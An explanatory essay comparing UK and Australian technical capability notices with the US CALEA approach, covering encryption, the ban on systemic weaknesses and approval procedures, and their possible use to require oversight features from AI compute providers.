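# Technical capability notices in the UK and Australia as an alternative to industry-wide mandates for compute oversight

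## Two ways to make a company build access for the state

A technical capability notice is a government order requiring one named company to build or keep a technical ability to help the authorities, such as a way to copy a customer's phone calls or produce stored messages in readable form. The police or an intelligence agency still need a warrant or similar legal permission to listen to the calls or read the messages. The notice is meant to ensure that the company can comply with that warrant or permission.

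The United Kingdom created this power in the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, and Australia followed with its Assistance and Access Act in 2018. The United States had already addressed the same difficulty in its *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (CALEA) of 1994, which puts the duty on every telecommunications carrier, with no order to any particular company. Lawmakers wrote all three acts with phone calls and messages in mind. A government faces the same choice between ordering one company and binding a whole industry when it wants something from the companies that rent out computing power for artificial intelligence, such as their customers' identities or the ability to stop a job running on their machines.

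### A warrant needs something to work on

A judge's warrant can give the police permission to listen to one suspect's calls, but they still need a way to get the calls. The warrant is useful only if the telephone exchange can pick the suspect's calls out of its traffic, copy them and pass the copies to the police, without alerting the suspect or intercepting the neighbours' calls.

For decades, the telephone network happened to be built in a way that made wiretapping fairly easy. Each home telephone had its own pair of wires, and the police could isolate a target's line with very little help from the phone company, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Telecommunications Carrier Assistance to the Government* (1994), the report that accompanied the CALEA bill. New services made wiretapping harder. A call that the exchange forwards to another number never travels down the suspect's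 own wires, so a tap there misses it. Mobile networks could handle only a limited number of intercepts at a time. In April 1994 the FBI gave Congress details of 183 cases in which technical obstacles had hampered authorised surveillance. Of these, 54 were caused by the limit on mobile intercepts, and 33 by an inability to capture the digits a suspect dialled at the same time as the sound.

The FBI wanted the law and had begun its count with an informal survey, so the total should be read with some caution. But Congress's own auditors also found that police had trouble tapping several of the newer services. When a senator asked the telephone industry's chief spokesman whether the police would soon lose much of their ability to tap, he said this was probably true for some new services.

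The exchange's ability to copy a call is a standing capability, meaning a technical ability that a company keeps ready whether or not anyone is using it. The warrant is an authorisation, the legal permission that the authorities need before they use the capability in a particular case. Either can exist without the other. In the 183 cases, the authorities had authorisation but no adequate capability. An exchange that can copy any call has the capability even when no judge has signed a warrant.

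A law can also require a company to help with a warrant without requiring it to prepare for one, and American law took roughly this approach for more than twenty years. In 1970, a federal appeals court held that courts could not force a local telephone company to assist with an FBI wiretap after it had refused. Within two months, Congress responded by allowing wiretap orders to direct a company to supply whatever facilities and technical assistance the tap needed. The Supreme Court read that provision broadly in 1977, but the House Judiciary Committee pointed out that no court had ever ruled on whether a company had to design its network so that a tap would succeed. Building equipment in advance for a request that may never arrive is a much heavier duty than helping with existing equipment, and CALEA and the British and Australian notices impose that heavier duty.

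All three statutes separate the duty to build access from the legal authorisation to use it. Under CALEA, as codified in the U.S. Code, carriers must be able to isolate a customer's communications for the government "pursuant to a court order or other lawful authorization". The British Act ties each notice to a list of "relevant authorisations", which are warrants and permissions that officials must obtain under other parts of the Act. Australia's industry assistance framework does not replace the need for a warrant, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Telecommunications (Interception and Access) Act 1979 Annual Report 2024–25* (2026). The authorities mostly gain speed and reliability from a notice. Once a company has carried one out, it can act "quickly and securely" when a warrant arrives, according to *Useful Definitions*, a glossary from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's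 Office (IPCO), which oversees the use of these powers in the UK.

The separation is legally sound, but it can mislead as a description of risk, because a warrant requirement restrains only people who comply with it. The capability is always present in the system, and an intruder or a dishonest employee who finds a way into it can use it without a warrant. *Talking in the Dark*, a scholarly article on lawful access to encrypted information, proposes as a rule of honest debate that governments must not present safeguards on warrants as safeguards on the access mechanism. The British authorities do take the danger seriously. Under the UK government's *Notices regime code of practice* (2025), a notice may require security vetting for staff who can reach the interception systems, and audit systems to show that nobody has altered the list of targets without permission. These measures protect the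 mechanism itself, and they would be largely unnecessary if warrants gave enough protection.

### One company or the whole industry

Under an industry-wide duty, the legislature names a class of companies and states what they must be able to do, and each company must comply whether or not it receives an individual order. CALEA is the model case. Congress passed it in October 1994, and the capability duty took effect four years later, which gave carriers time to change their equipment.

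With a notice, the duty begins when the government picks a company. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, a Secretary of State, one of the senior ministers in the UK government, gives the notice after a senior judge has approved the decision. The notice sets out the obligations, the steps the company must take to meet them, and the time it has for each step. It can contain only the kinds of obligation that published regulations already list. So the British model also has a public rule, which limits what the government may ask for, and the government uses notices to choose which companies must do it. This part of the Act came into force in March 2018.

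A company that never receives a notice has no duty to build anything under this power, but if it receives a warrant, it must take whatever steps are reasonably practicable to comply. The UK government expects to give notices only to operators that repeatedly have to carry out warrants or similar demands. This makes sense, as there is little point in paying for a permanent capability at a company that the police approach once in five years.

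The Australian Parliament's *Telecommunications and Other Legislation Amendment (Assistance and Access) Bill 2018* (2018) added a part called "Industry assistance" to the Telecommunications Act of 1997. The new part sets out three powers of increasing strength. Under a technical assistance request, an agency asks a company for voluntary help. A technical assistance notice compels help that the company can already give. A technical capability notice can require a company to build an ability it does not yet have.

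The United States dealt with companies one by one before it gave up that approach. When police had trouble carrying out a wiretap, they negotiated a fix with the local telephone monopoly. The House Judiciary Committee objected that these deals escaped public knowledge and legislative oversight. It also said the approach was becoming "increasingly untenable" after the break-up of the Bell telephone monopoly multiplied the number of companies and services. I think the evidence suggests that these criticisms apply only partly to notices, since the old arrangements were voluntary and a British or Australian notice is binding.

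The worry about oversight still applies. The workload also still grows with the number of companies, because each one requires its own consultation, decision and order, and the order must be kept up to date.

An industry-wide duty is also hard to draft because legislators must decide which companies it covers. Earlier versions of the American bill covered all providers of electronic communications services, which the committee observed meant every business and institution in the country. The committee narrowed the bill to telecommunications carriers. Any such limit can exempt companies whose help would be useful while making others pay for a capability that the police may never use.

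### End-to-end encryption

Most disputes about notices concern end-to-end encryption. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Many providers hold a key and can unscramble a customer's data when they receive a warrant. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient hold the keys, so the provider cannot read the message, as Index on Censorship's *Breaking encryption is legally and practically unworkable* (2025) explains. WhatsApp, which the campaign group says has 42 million users in the UK, works this way. Such a company cannot comply with a warrant for the content of a message, just as a telephone exchange that cannot copy calls cannot comply with a wiretap warrant.

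The UK government answers critics by distinguishing capability from authorisation. Under its code, a notice does not make a company remove encryption as such, but it may make the company maintain the ability to remove it when a warrant comes. This is a good answer for a company that already holds the keys, since nothing changes for customers until there is a warrant. It is much weaker for a company that offers end-to-end encryption, which has to alter its system so that somebody besides the sender and the recipient can get at the messages. Its users then no longer have the service they signed up for, even if the police never take an interest in them. The British notice to Apple over iCloud storage raised this problem. A tribunal confirmed the notice's existence in November 2026, according to *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026).

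Encryption does not always prevent the police from accessing data. Schneier (2026), in *End-to-End Encryption and “Going Dark”*, reproduces the abstract of an article that separates five ways end-to-end encryption operates in practice, each with different consequences for lawful access. The article expresses scepticism about government demands for limits on encryption, partly because the same technique protects ordinary web traffic and corporate networks.

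### Companies that rent out computing power

A compute provider sells or rents the large-scale computing used to train and run AI models. The most advanced models need data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips. These data centres cost so much to build that AI developers often rent capacity from firms such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) also includes companies that run such data centres mainly for themselves, so that a developer cannot avoid the rules by calling its own use internal.

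An oversight feature is a function that a compute provider would build for public oversight. Heim and colleagues suggest several. A provider could verify who its customers are, as banks do, and record how much computing each one uses. It could work out whether a large job is training a new model or running a finished one, and measure how much computing the job uses. It could report very large training runs to the government, restrict or cut off customers that break the rules, and guard the models on its machines against theft.

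Much of this looks feasible, though Heim and colleagues argue for it without testing a working system. Providers already collect billing records and basic data on how customers use the hardware, which is probably enough to recognise a big training run and estimate its size. It is not enough to tell what data went into the training or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. To check those things, the provider would need to see the customer's code and data, and the privacy problem then begins to resemble the one with encrypted messages. Heim and colleagues also say that researchers have yet to solve the problem of customers who evade oversight by disguising what a job is doing.

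Some of these features fit the wiretap pattern well. A provider could build a way to suspend jobs but use it only after receiving a lawful order. It could also keep records and hand them over only in response to a warrant, which Heim and colleagues think will often be the right arrangement. Identity checks and automatic reports, by contrast, operate continuously on every customer they cover, and no judge reviews each case. The decision to require such a feature is then almost the only decision anyone makes, so it matters much more who makes it and whether the public can see it.

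A government could make a public rule requiring all compute providers to build in the oversight features it wants, as Congress did for telephone carriers. It could instead issue individual orders to the providers that matter most, as ministers can in Britain and Australia.

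## Who can be given a notice and what it can require

Both countries limit which companies ministers can send a notice to and what it can require. In Britain, ministers must choose from a published list of obligations and then weigh the benefits against the costs. Australian law covers many more kinds of company but prohibits some demands, mainly those that would weaken encryption for people the police are not investigating.

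### Which companies count in Britain

Under section 253 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, a Secretary of State can give a notice only to a relevant operator, which means a postal operator, a telecommunications operator, or anyone proposing to become either. The government can therefore ask for a capability while a company is still designing its service.

The legal definition of "telecommunications operator" covers much more than phone companies. The government's *Notices regime code of practice* says the definition is deliberately broad so that it stays relevant to new technologies. Web-based email, messaging apps and cloud-based services all fall within it. An online marketplace counts to the extent that it offers messaging, and a hotel or airport lounge may count because it gives guests a connection. The company needs a link to the UK, but a foreign company has one if it serves people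 there or controls a system that another company uses to serve them. It is less clear whether the definition covers a company that rents out computing power for AI.

The minister can give a notice only if he or she considers it necessary to ensure that a company can provide any help required under a relevant authorisation, and considers the required work proportionate to its aim. A Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must also approve the decision. Relevant authorisations cover interception, the collection of communications data (who contacted whom, when and where, but not what they said) and equipment interference (hacking into a device). They include bulk warrants as well as targeted ones.

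### The public list of obligations

The Act calls the requirements that a notice can impose "applicable obligations". Before listing them in regulations, ministers must consult the companies likely to be affected and the Technical Advisory Board, which has members from both industry and government. Both Houses of Parliament then vote on the list.

Ministers made the current list, *The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018* (2018), in March 2018. Its longest part deals with interception. A notice can require a telecommunications operator to be able to:

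- intercept a person's communications and hand over the results within one working day of receiving the warrant, unless the notice allows longer
- capture everything the warrant covers and, where reasonably practicable, hand over nothing else
- send the material to an agreed hand-over point, as near to real time as is reasonably practicable
- deliver it in intelligible form where reasonably practicable, which can mean removing encryption
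- run interception equipment that is at least as reliable as the network it taps
- show an auditor that the intercepted communications are the ones in the warrant.

The company may also have to follow security standards that reduce the risk of outsiders learning about a warrant. It may have to tell the government, within a reasonable time, about planned changes to its service and about new services it is developing. This gives officials a chance to object before an engineering change removes a capability they rely on.

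The list also includes the capacity to intercept 1 in 10,000 of a service's UK users at the same time, or fewer if the notice says so. WhatsApp has 42 million British users, so a notice could require it to be able to intercept at most 4,200 people at once. This stops a minister from using a notice to order a system that could intercept a large share of the population simultaneously, but it does not limit how many people the authorities can intercept one after another over a year.

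*The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018* exempt telecommunications operators from the heaviest obligations, those on interception and hacking, if they serve 10,000 people or fewer and do not intend to serve more. These operators can still receive a notice about communications data. Companies whose only telecommunications service is part of banking, insurance, investment or other financial services are exempt from all three sets of obligations.

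For communications data, the company must be able to find and disclose the records without undue delay, and it may have to install equipment that the government supplies. For hacking, it must maintain the capability for "interference with equipment to be carried out" and be able to send the authorities any specified data they need for the interference. Postal operators have a shorter list of requirements, which includes being able to open, copy and reseal any item.

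The public can see from the list what kinds of capability the state can demand, and a company's lawyers can check a notice against it. But the obligations are general. One is to provide or develop any apparatus, systems, facilities or services needed for the interception capability, which could mean a single server or the redesign of a whole product. The notice can specify how the company is to meet each obligation, but the public does not see those details.

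Privacy International's *PI response to Home Office consultation on codes of practice* gives the example of a notice that makes a company send out false security updates. The campaign group was discussing technical capability notices together with two other kinds of notice. The 2018 list does not mention updates, but the concern is plausible because ministers worded the hacking obligations broadly and a fake update is an obvious way to get into someone's device.

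### Removing encryption

The most disputed item on the British list is the ability to remove "electronic protection", which includes encryption. The operator must be able to remove protection that it or someone acting for it applied, but only where removal is reasonably practicable. Alternatively, the operator can let the authority that holds the warrant remove the protection. The regulations do not repeat "reasonably practicable" for this alternative, though an operator can hardly let the authority remove protection that it has no means of removing itself.

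Suppose a customer encrypts a file with their own software and uploads it to a storage company, which encrypts everything it stores. A notice can require the company to be able to remove the encryption it applied, but not the encryption the customer applied.

End-to-end encryption is harder to classify because the company holds no key but wrote the encryption software, so the government can argue that the protection is the company's own. If that is right, a company is still bound by the obligation after giving up its keys, and the remaining dispute is whether it could reasonably build a way to remove the protection.

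Before giving a notice, the minister must take into account its likely benefits, the number of users, the technical feasibility, the cost and any other effect on the company, under Part 9 of the Act. If the notice would require the company to remove encryption, the minister must consider in particular the feasibility and cost of doing so. The government must contribute to what companies spend on complying with the Act, and its contribution can never be nil.

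The code of practice adds that the minister should consider the security of the affected systems, especially their encryption, and whether something less intrusive would work. None of these considerations rules out a notice by itself. A minister who accepts that a notice would make millions of users less secure can still give it if they consider the benefit large enough and the judge approves.

### Other operators and companies abroad

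A 2024 amendment widened the necessity test in section 253. Originally, a notice had to be necessary to ensure that the company receiving it could assist with a warrant. The minister can now also give one company a notice so that "another relevant operator" can assist.

This matters when one company runs a service and another controls the technology behind it. For example, a British subsidiary might receive the warrants for a messaging app while its American parent writes the software. Only the parent can build the capability, and the new wording lets the minister order it to do so for the subsidiary's benefit. The notice still binds only the company that receives it. The tests for varying a notice, or for renewing it after two years, lack the new wording and still concern only the recipient's own ability to help. A company holding a notice for another operator's benefit might be able to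 use that mismatch to resist renewal.

The UK government can give a notice to a company outside the UK and require it to act outside the UK. Delivery is unlikely to be an obstacle, because the government can send the notice electronically or leave it at the company's main British office. If the company has no such office, the government can deliver the notice to any place in the UK where the company does business. The foreign company has the same duty to comply as a British one.

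The UK government can enforce fewer kinds of notice against companies abroad than against companies in the UK. If a company in the UK ignores a notice, the government can ask a civil court for an injunction, whatever the notice is about. Section 255(10) and (11) allow this against a company abroad only if the notice relates to interception warrants or to the ordinary authorisations for communications data, which excludes notices about hacking or about acquiring communications data in bulk. An American company that refused to help build a way into its customers' phones for a hacking warrant would breach its duty under UK law, but the government could not get an injunction against it under section 255.

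Even where the government can get an injunction, the order will probably be most effective against companies with staff or property in Britain. Under the code, the minister may consider whether compliance would conflict with the law of the company's home country, but section 255 does not make such a conflict a defence.

### Australia's three steps

Australia's three powers are in Part 15 of the *Telecommunications Act 1997* and took effect on 8 December 2018, according to the Department of Home Affairs. They differ in who can use them and what they can require.

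| | Technical assistance request | Technical assistance notice | Technical capability notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives it | The head of an intelligence agency, a police force, or a crime or anti-corruption commission | The head of ASIO (the domestic intelligence agency), a police force, or a crime or anti-corruption commission | The Attorney-General, when ASIO, a police force or a commission asks |
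| Must the company comply? | No | Yes | Yes, as far as it can |
| Can it cover help the company can already give? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can it cover building a new ability? | Yes, if the company agrees | No | Yes, but not an ability to remove encryption |

The Act separates the second power from the third by providing that the acts specified in a technical assistance notice "must not be directed towards ensuring" that a company is capable of helping. Police can use an assistance notice to make a company run a search tool it already has, for instance, but if the company has to develop the tool first, they need the Attorney-General to give a capability notice. The head of a police force can therefore compel one-off help, but only the Attorney-General can compel a company to have a standing capability.

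Notices and requests also differ in the purposes they can serve. Both kinds of notice must serve national security or the enforcement of criminal law against serious offences, including foreign ones, which means offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years in prison. Requests can serve broader purposes. Australia's foreign intelligence service can ask for help in the interests of foreign relations or "national economic wellbeing", which would be a loose basis for a compulsory order. The agency must tell the company that a request is voluntary, and a company that complies is protected from civil lawsuits over what it does.

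### Fifteen kinds of provider

The companies that can receive a request or notice are called designated communications providers, and section 317C sorts them into fifteen categories. The first covers telephone and internet carriers. Another covers anyone who provides an "electronic service", such as an ordinary website, with at least one end-user in Australia. Others cover software developers, makers of phones and other customer equipment, makers of components for that equipment, and corporations that make, supply, install or maintain data processing devices.

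The Australian powers cover a much broader range of companies than the British rules. Britain exempts telecommunications operators with 10,000 customers or fewer from its interception and hacking obligations, whereas a foreign website can come within the Australian powers because of one user in Australia. Australian law also expressly names firms that only make parts for phones, which would be hard to describe as telecommunications operators. However, the authorities can ask a company for help only in connection with the "eligible activities" listed for its category. For a maker of phones, for example, these are making or supplying phones for use, or likely use, in Australia.

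Section 317E then sets out the "listed acts or things" that companies may have to do. The list includes:

- removing encryption or other protection that the company applied
- providing technical information
- installing, testing or using software or equipment
- giving access to devices, services and software
- changing the characteristics of a service, or substituting another service for it
- telling the authorities about changes that affect the execution of a warrant
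- helping to conceal that an agency has done something covertly.

The two compulsory notices must keep to this list when they demand actual help, but a voluntary request can go beyond it. Under the last item, a company's duty to conceal does not extend to making false or misleading statements or acting dishonestly, which bears on the false updates in Privacy International's example. This exception applies only to that item, so it is not a general rule against deception.

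For a notice that orders a company to build something, the Act uses a shorter list that leaves out the removal of encryption. The Attorney-General can therefore order a company to remove encryption it can already remove, but cannot use the standard list to make it develop that ability. The Home Affairs Minister can add new kinds of help by a formal instrument, but these must still comply with the prohibitions elsewhere in Part 15.

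### The ban on systemic weaknesses

The most important prohibition is in section 317ZG. No request or notice may have the effect of making a company build a systemic weakness or systemic vulnerability into a form of electronic protection, or of stopping it from fixing one. The prohibition expressly covers building a new decryption capability and doing anything that makes systemic methods of encryption or authentication less effective. Any part of a notice that breaks this rule has no effect.

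A systemic weakness is one that "affects a whole class of technology". The definition excludes a weakness that a company selectively introduces to technology connected with a particular person, even if that person's identity is not yet known.

Suppose police have a warrant for a suspect's locked phone, which erases its data after ten wrong passcodes. They want the manufacturer to send that phone a software update removing the limit. The Act treats a particular update on a particular person's device as a "target technology", so the change is not systemic under the definition. But even a targeted weakness breaks the ban if it is likely to jeopardise the security of information held by anybody else, which means creating a material risk that an unauthorised outsider could get at it. An update that works only on that phone should not break the ban, but one that a thief could copy and use on other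 phones of the same model may well do so.

If the police ask the manufacturer to remove the limit from the operating system so that they can exploit the weakness whenever they have a warrant, every customer's phone will have that weakness. The ban should therefore apply even if the police promise to exploit the weakness against only one suspect.

The cases in between are less clear, partly because the Act does not define "class of technology". If the class is all encrypted messaging apps, a weakness in one company's app affects only part of the class, and a notice might lawfully require it. If one popular app is a class in itself, the same demand is unlawful. The rule on new decryption capabilities is also unclear. It has no exception for a tool that works on a single phone, although the definition of a systemic weakness excludes targeted changes. The phrase "for the avoidance of doubt" suggests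 that the rule only clarifies the ban, which would leave room for the single-phone tool, but a company could reasonably read the rule as extending the ban.

Defenders of the ban can reasonably answer that the word "class" matters less for changes to a suspect's phone. Under the second test, many cases depend on whether other people's information becomes less secure, which engineers can investigate. The meaning of "class" still matters for a change to a whole app, because the second test applies only to weaknesses that a company introduces selectively. However, the rule against making systemic encryption less effective would probably prohibit the worst of these changes. A company that disputes a proposed capability notice can also ask for an independent assessment of whether the notice would break the ban.

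### Interception and stored records

Other Australian limits keep capability notices from duplicating older surveillance laws. A notice cannot require a company to make a telecommunications service interceptable, or to build the system that delivers intercepted calls to the police. The Telecommunications (Interception and Access) Act 1979 deals with those capabilities. A notice also cannot make a company retain the kinds of communications records that the Act covers, or log the websites its internet customers visit. The Attorney-General therefore cannot use a notice to extend interception or data-retention duties to companies that the Act leaves out.

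The two countries therefore use the same name for rather different tools. The longest part of the British list covers the ability to intercept calls and messages, which an Australian capability notice cannot require.

An Australian notice also has no effect to the extent that it would make a company do something for which the agency itself needs a warrant or authorisation. But it can require the company to help carry out a warrant the agency has obtained.

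### Fines and foreign law

Australia backs its compulsory notices with fines. The maximum is 47,619 penalty units, the unit in which Australian law sets fines, for a company other than a carrier, and 238 for an individual. Carriers face penalties under a different part of the Act. The authorities can also seek an injunction. The enforcement rules extend to conduct outside Australia, without the British distinction between interception and hacking.

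But a company that faces a fine for refusing to act in a foreign country has a defence if it can prove the act would break that country's law. This is much firmer protection than in Britain, where a conflict of laws is something for the minister to consider. The defence covers only acts abroad, so a foreign company with engineers in Australia could not use it to refuse work those engineers can do there.

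### Prohibitions and balancing

In Australia, the Attorney-General must be satisfied that a capability notice is reasonable and proportionate, taking into account the company's legitimate interests, the alternatives, and the public's expectations about privacy and cybersecurity. Compliance must also be practicable and technically feasible. The Australian test is stricter than the British one on feasibility, because it is a condition of giving the notice, while in Britain it is only one factor the minister must take into account.

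The bigger difference is that a strong case can justify demanding a new decryption capability in Britain but not in Australia. Suppose a cloud company offers backups that only its customers can unlock, and the police want it to build a way in. In Australia, this appears to be a new decryption capability. If it is, the demand has no effect, however serious the crimes under investigation. A British minister would consider whether the company could build it, what it would cost, and whether the benefit justified the loss of security. If the minister decided the demand was justified and the judge agreed, the company would have to start work.

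## Consultation and approval before a notice is given

In both countries, the government has to consult a company before giving it a notice. The minister who wants the notice also needs approval from a judge in Britain, or from another minister in Australia. In Australia, a former judge examines the proposal only if the company asks.

| Stage | Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Opening move | Officials talk to the company informally | ASIO, a police force or a commission asks the Attorney-General for a notice |
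| Consultation | The minister consults the company, with no minimum period | The Attorney-General sends a written proposal and normally allows at least 28 days for a reply |
| Expert assessment before the decision | None required | A technical expert and a former judge, if the company asks |
| Decision | A Secretary of State, with a Judicial Commissioner's approval | The Attorney-General, with the Communications Minister's approval |
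| Life of the notice | Two years, renewable | 180 days by default and at most 12 months, unless the company agrees to an extension |

### Talks with the company in Britain

Section 255 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* requires a minister to consult a company before giving it a notice, but does not specify how or for how long. Most of the detail is in the government's *Notices regime code of practice*, which describes informal talks followed by a formal consultation.

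Informal talks with the company usually start long before a notice is given. Staff from the intelligence agencies and the National Technical Assistance Centre, which advises companies on interception systems, explain what a notice might require so that the company can work out how the notice would affect it.

The formal consultation starts once the government considers a notice appropriate. The minister can leave it to officials, who must discuss with the company the factors the minister has to weigh, such as cost and feasibility. They must also discuss the design of the capability, so that the company does not build something that fails to meet the notice. The two sides must agree on details such as how quickly the company will install security updates on its interception equipment.

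If the company objects to the cost or thinks the work is impossible, it should say so at this stage. It should also raise any conflict with foreign law, and the minister must work with the company to find a way to comply that avoids the conflict. The minister has to take any remaining objections into account but can still give the notice.

The informal talks may well give a company more influence than the formal ones, because the government has not yet decided what it wants. They also give officials influence, because a company that expects a notice might change its product voluntarily to avoid one. No minister then has to justify the change, and no judge examines it. The talks are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how often this happens.

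### The minister's decision

After the consultation, the minister applies the tests of necessity and proportionality. The necessity test covers only whether a company needs to be able to help with a warrant. Whoever later issues the warrant decides whether that help is necessary to solve a serious crime.

Proportionality therefore has to be the main limit on notices. Suppose a small messaging company receives three warrants a year and cannot carry them out without equipment that would cost £20 million. A notice may well be necessary, since the company will not have the capability without one. The minister would find it much harder to argue that £20 million is proportionate to three warrants a year.

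### What the British judge checks

A Judicial Commissioner must then approve the decision. The Home Office consultation paper *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* (2024) calls this a "double lock" because the minister and the judge must both agree.

The Commissioner reviews the minister's conclusions on necessity and proportionality, using the principles a court would apply on judicial review. In such a review, a court checks that a public authority acted lawfully by asking whether it stayed within its powers, followed a fair procedure, considered the relevant factors and reached a conclusion that a reasonable authority could reach. The court does not normally ask whether it would have made the same decision. When a decision interferes with a human right such as privacy, British courts look more closely at whether the interference is proportionate, but they still give ministers considerable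 leeway on national security.

The Act also requires Commissioners to take enough care to meet their own privacy duties. These include considering both whether something less intrusive would work and the public interest in secure telecommunications systems. A Commissioner who simply accepted the minister's word on these points would breach the Act.

I think this makes the approval more than a formality but less than a fresh decision. A Commissioner should reject a notice if the minister ignored an obvious security risk or had no evidence that the capability would be useful. If the minister considered the risk properly and reasonable people could disagree about whether the benefit justifies the risk, the Commissioner will probably approve the notice.

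The quality of the review before approval also depends on what the Commissioner sees. Section 254, which governs the approval, does not require the Commissioner to hear from the company or an independent engineer, so the company's objections may reach the Commissioner only through the government's account of the consultation. A company can put its case directly to a Commissioner if it asks for a review after receiving the notice, and the Technical Advisory Board also becomes involved only at that stage.

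A Commissioner who refuses approval must give written reasons. The minister can then drop the notice or ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the most senior of the Commissioners, to decide instead. The code allows no appeal if the Investigatory Powers Commissioner also refuses, or made the original refusal.

Once a Commissioner has approved the decision, the government delivers the notice to a person it and the company agreed on during the consultation, or to a senior executive if they agreed on no one. The notice takes effect at once, but it can set separate deadlines for different pieces of work.

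### Australia's written proposal

The Australian process is more formal from the start. Part 15 of the Telecommunications Act requires the Attorney-General to send the company a written consultation notice that sets out the proposal and invites a response (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025, April 2025 version).

Section 317W gives the company at least 28 days to respond, unless the Attorney-General is satisfied that the matter is urgent, allowing 28 days is impracticable, or the company waives the minimum. In all three cases, the Attorney-General must still send the written proposal and consider any response that arrives in time. But the Act sets no shorter minimum for urgent cases, so the Attorney-General could allow only two days.

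When judging whether the notice is reasonable and proportionate, the Attorney-General must consider whether another form of industry help would intrude less on people the agencies are not investigating.

The Attorney-General also needs approval from the Communications Minister, whose department administers the *Telecommunications Act 1997*. That minister must consider the aims of the notice, the company's legitimate interests, and the effect on the efficiency and international competitiveness of the Australian telecommunications industry. The minister could refuse a notice because it would make foreign customers distrust Australian products.

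Requiring the Communications Minister's approval gives somebody other than the security agencies' usual minister a chance to object. However, the Communications Minister belongs to the same government and does not have to hear from the company. The Attorney-General can make the case for the notice directly to the Communications Minister, who can approve it orally as long as a written record follows within 48 hours.

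The Attorney-General must tell an oversight body within seven days of giving the notice. This body is the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security if the notice is for ASIO, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman if it is for the police or a commission. The notice remains valid even if the Attorney-General fails to tell the oversight body.

### The assessment panel

A company that receives a consultation notice can demand an independent assessment of the proposal under section 317WA. Australia's Attorney-General must then appoint two assessors. One must have a high security clearance and the technical knowledge to judge whether the proposal would create a systemic weakness. The other must be a former judge with five years' service, which can be in a district court.

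The assessors must consult both the company and the agency that wants the notice. They consider whether:

- the notice would break the ban on systemic weaknesses
- its requirements are reasonable and proportionate
- compliance is practicable and technically feasible
- it is the least intrusive measure that would work.

The assessors who review a proposed Australian notice must give the greatest weight to whether it would breach the ban on systemic weaknesses. Their report goes to the Attorney-General, the company and the relevant oversight body.

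The panel could be very useful to a company with a good technical argument. An engineer with security clearance can examine the design and explain, for instance, why a tool meant for one phone would also work on others.

But the Attorney-General chooses both assessors and only has to "have regard to" their report. Section 317WA does not expressly require the Attorney-General to wait for the report before giving the notice, although not waiting would defeat much of the assessment's purpose.

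An adverse report still matters because the ban on systemic weaknesses applies whatever the Attorney-General believes. If the Attorney-General ignored the assessors on this point, the company might be able to lawfully disregard at least part of the notice.

The company must request the assessment before the deadline in the consultation notice. In an urgent case with a two-day deadline, it would have to understand the proposal, find lawyers and decide whether to ask for a panel in that time. Officials are also most likely to have prepared urgent proposals in a hurry, so companies have the least time to request an assessment in some of the cases that most need one.

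### A judge's veto or an expert report

In Britain, a judge can stop any notice, including one that the company has accepted without complaint. This matters because a company may have little reason to fight for its users if the government is paying for the work and nobody outside will hear about it. In Australia, no judge or independent expert has to review a notice before it takes effect if the company accepts it without complaint.

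The Australian panel examines a wider range of questions than the British judge and has to hear from the company. Its technical member can tell the former judge whether the government's engineering claims are correct. This is probably a better way to find a serious flaw in a disputed design than having a judge review the minister's reasoning. It is much less reliable for stopping the notice, because the ministers still make the decision.

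A government could combine the two. James Renwick, who reviewed Australia's security laws as the country's Independent National Security Legislation Monitor, recommended something close to this in his 2020 report *Trust But Verify*. He proposed that the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, should approve both kinds of compulsory notice through a new division, led by a retired judge and with access to technical experts.

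Renwick argued that companies and the public would have more reason to trust the powers if the person approving their use was independent of the government agencies and understood the technology.

Parliament had not made this change by April 2025. The version of the Act that the Federal Register of Legislation published that month still leaves the decision on a capability notice to the Attorney-General and the Communications Minister.

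One argument for keeping ministers involved is that they answer to Parliament, while a tribunal member does not. This argument would be stronger if Parliament could see the notices and question ministers about them. Britain also shows that a country can involve both ministers and independent reviewers, since a minister there makes the decision before a judge reviews it.

### How long a notice lasts

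Under the 2024 amendments, British notices expire after two years unless the government renews them. The minister can renew a notice only in its last 30 days. To do so, the minister must consult the company again, consider the notice still necessary and proportionate, and get a Judicial Commissioner's approval.

For example, a notice given on 1 June 2026 lapses at the end of 31 May 2028 unless the minister renews it between 2 May and that date. The next two years start on 1 June 2028, whichever day the minister renews it.

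A minister can also extend a notice by adding requirements to it. If the minister adds one to the same notice in 2027, the notice will last until the end of May 2030 without a renewal. A Judicial Commissioner has to approve the change and consider whether the whole notice is still proportionate, but the necessity test covers only the addition. A small addition can therefore keep the original requirements in force for two more years without the Commissioner checking whether they are still necessary. The minister has a separate duty to keep every notice under review.

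Australian notices last for a much shorter time. A notice lasts 180 days unless it specifies an expiry date, which can be no more than 12 months after the Attorney-General gives the notice. The Attorney-General can extend the notice by up to 12 months at a time, but only if the company agrees. Changing the notice's requirements cannot extend it.

The Attorney-General can get around the company's veto over extensions by letting the notice expire and replacing it with another in the same terms. The Attorney-General and the Communications Minister must both approve the replacement. If the replacement takes effect as soon as the old notice expires, the Attorney-General must consult the company but need not send a new consultation notice. The 28-day minimum then does not apply, and the company cannot demand a panel, since that right depends on receiving a consultation notice.

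The short limit makes sense for help with a particular investigation but is awkward for a standing capability, which may take a year to build and is meant to stay in place for many years. An Australian government that wanted a cloud company to maintain such a capability for ten years would need a long series of extensions or replacements. This would force ministers to review the notice regularly, but it would also encourage them to approve each replacement as routine.

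### Who pays for the work

In Britain, the government must contribute something to a company's costs, but section 249 lets the minister decide how much. The law would therefore allow a contribution of 10 per cent if the minister considered that appropriate.

The minister must agree the contribution before work begins. Under the code, the contribution can cover the costs of designing or buying interception systems, testing them, running them and eventually disposing of them. It can also cover some overheads, such as staff who deal only with these duties. The government can audit the company before paying.

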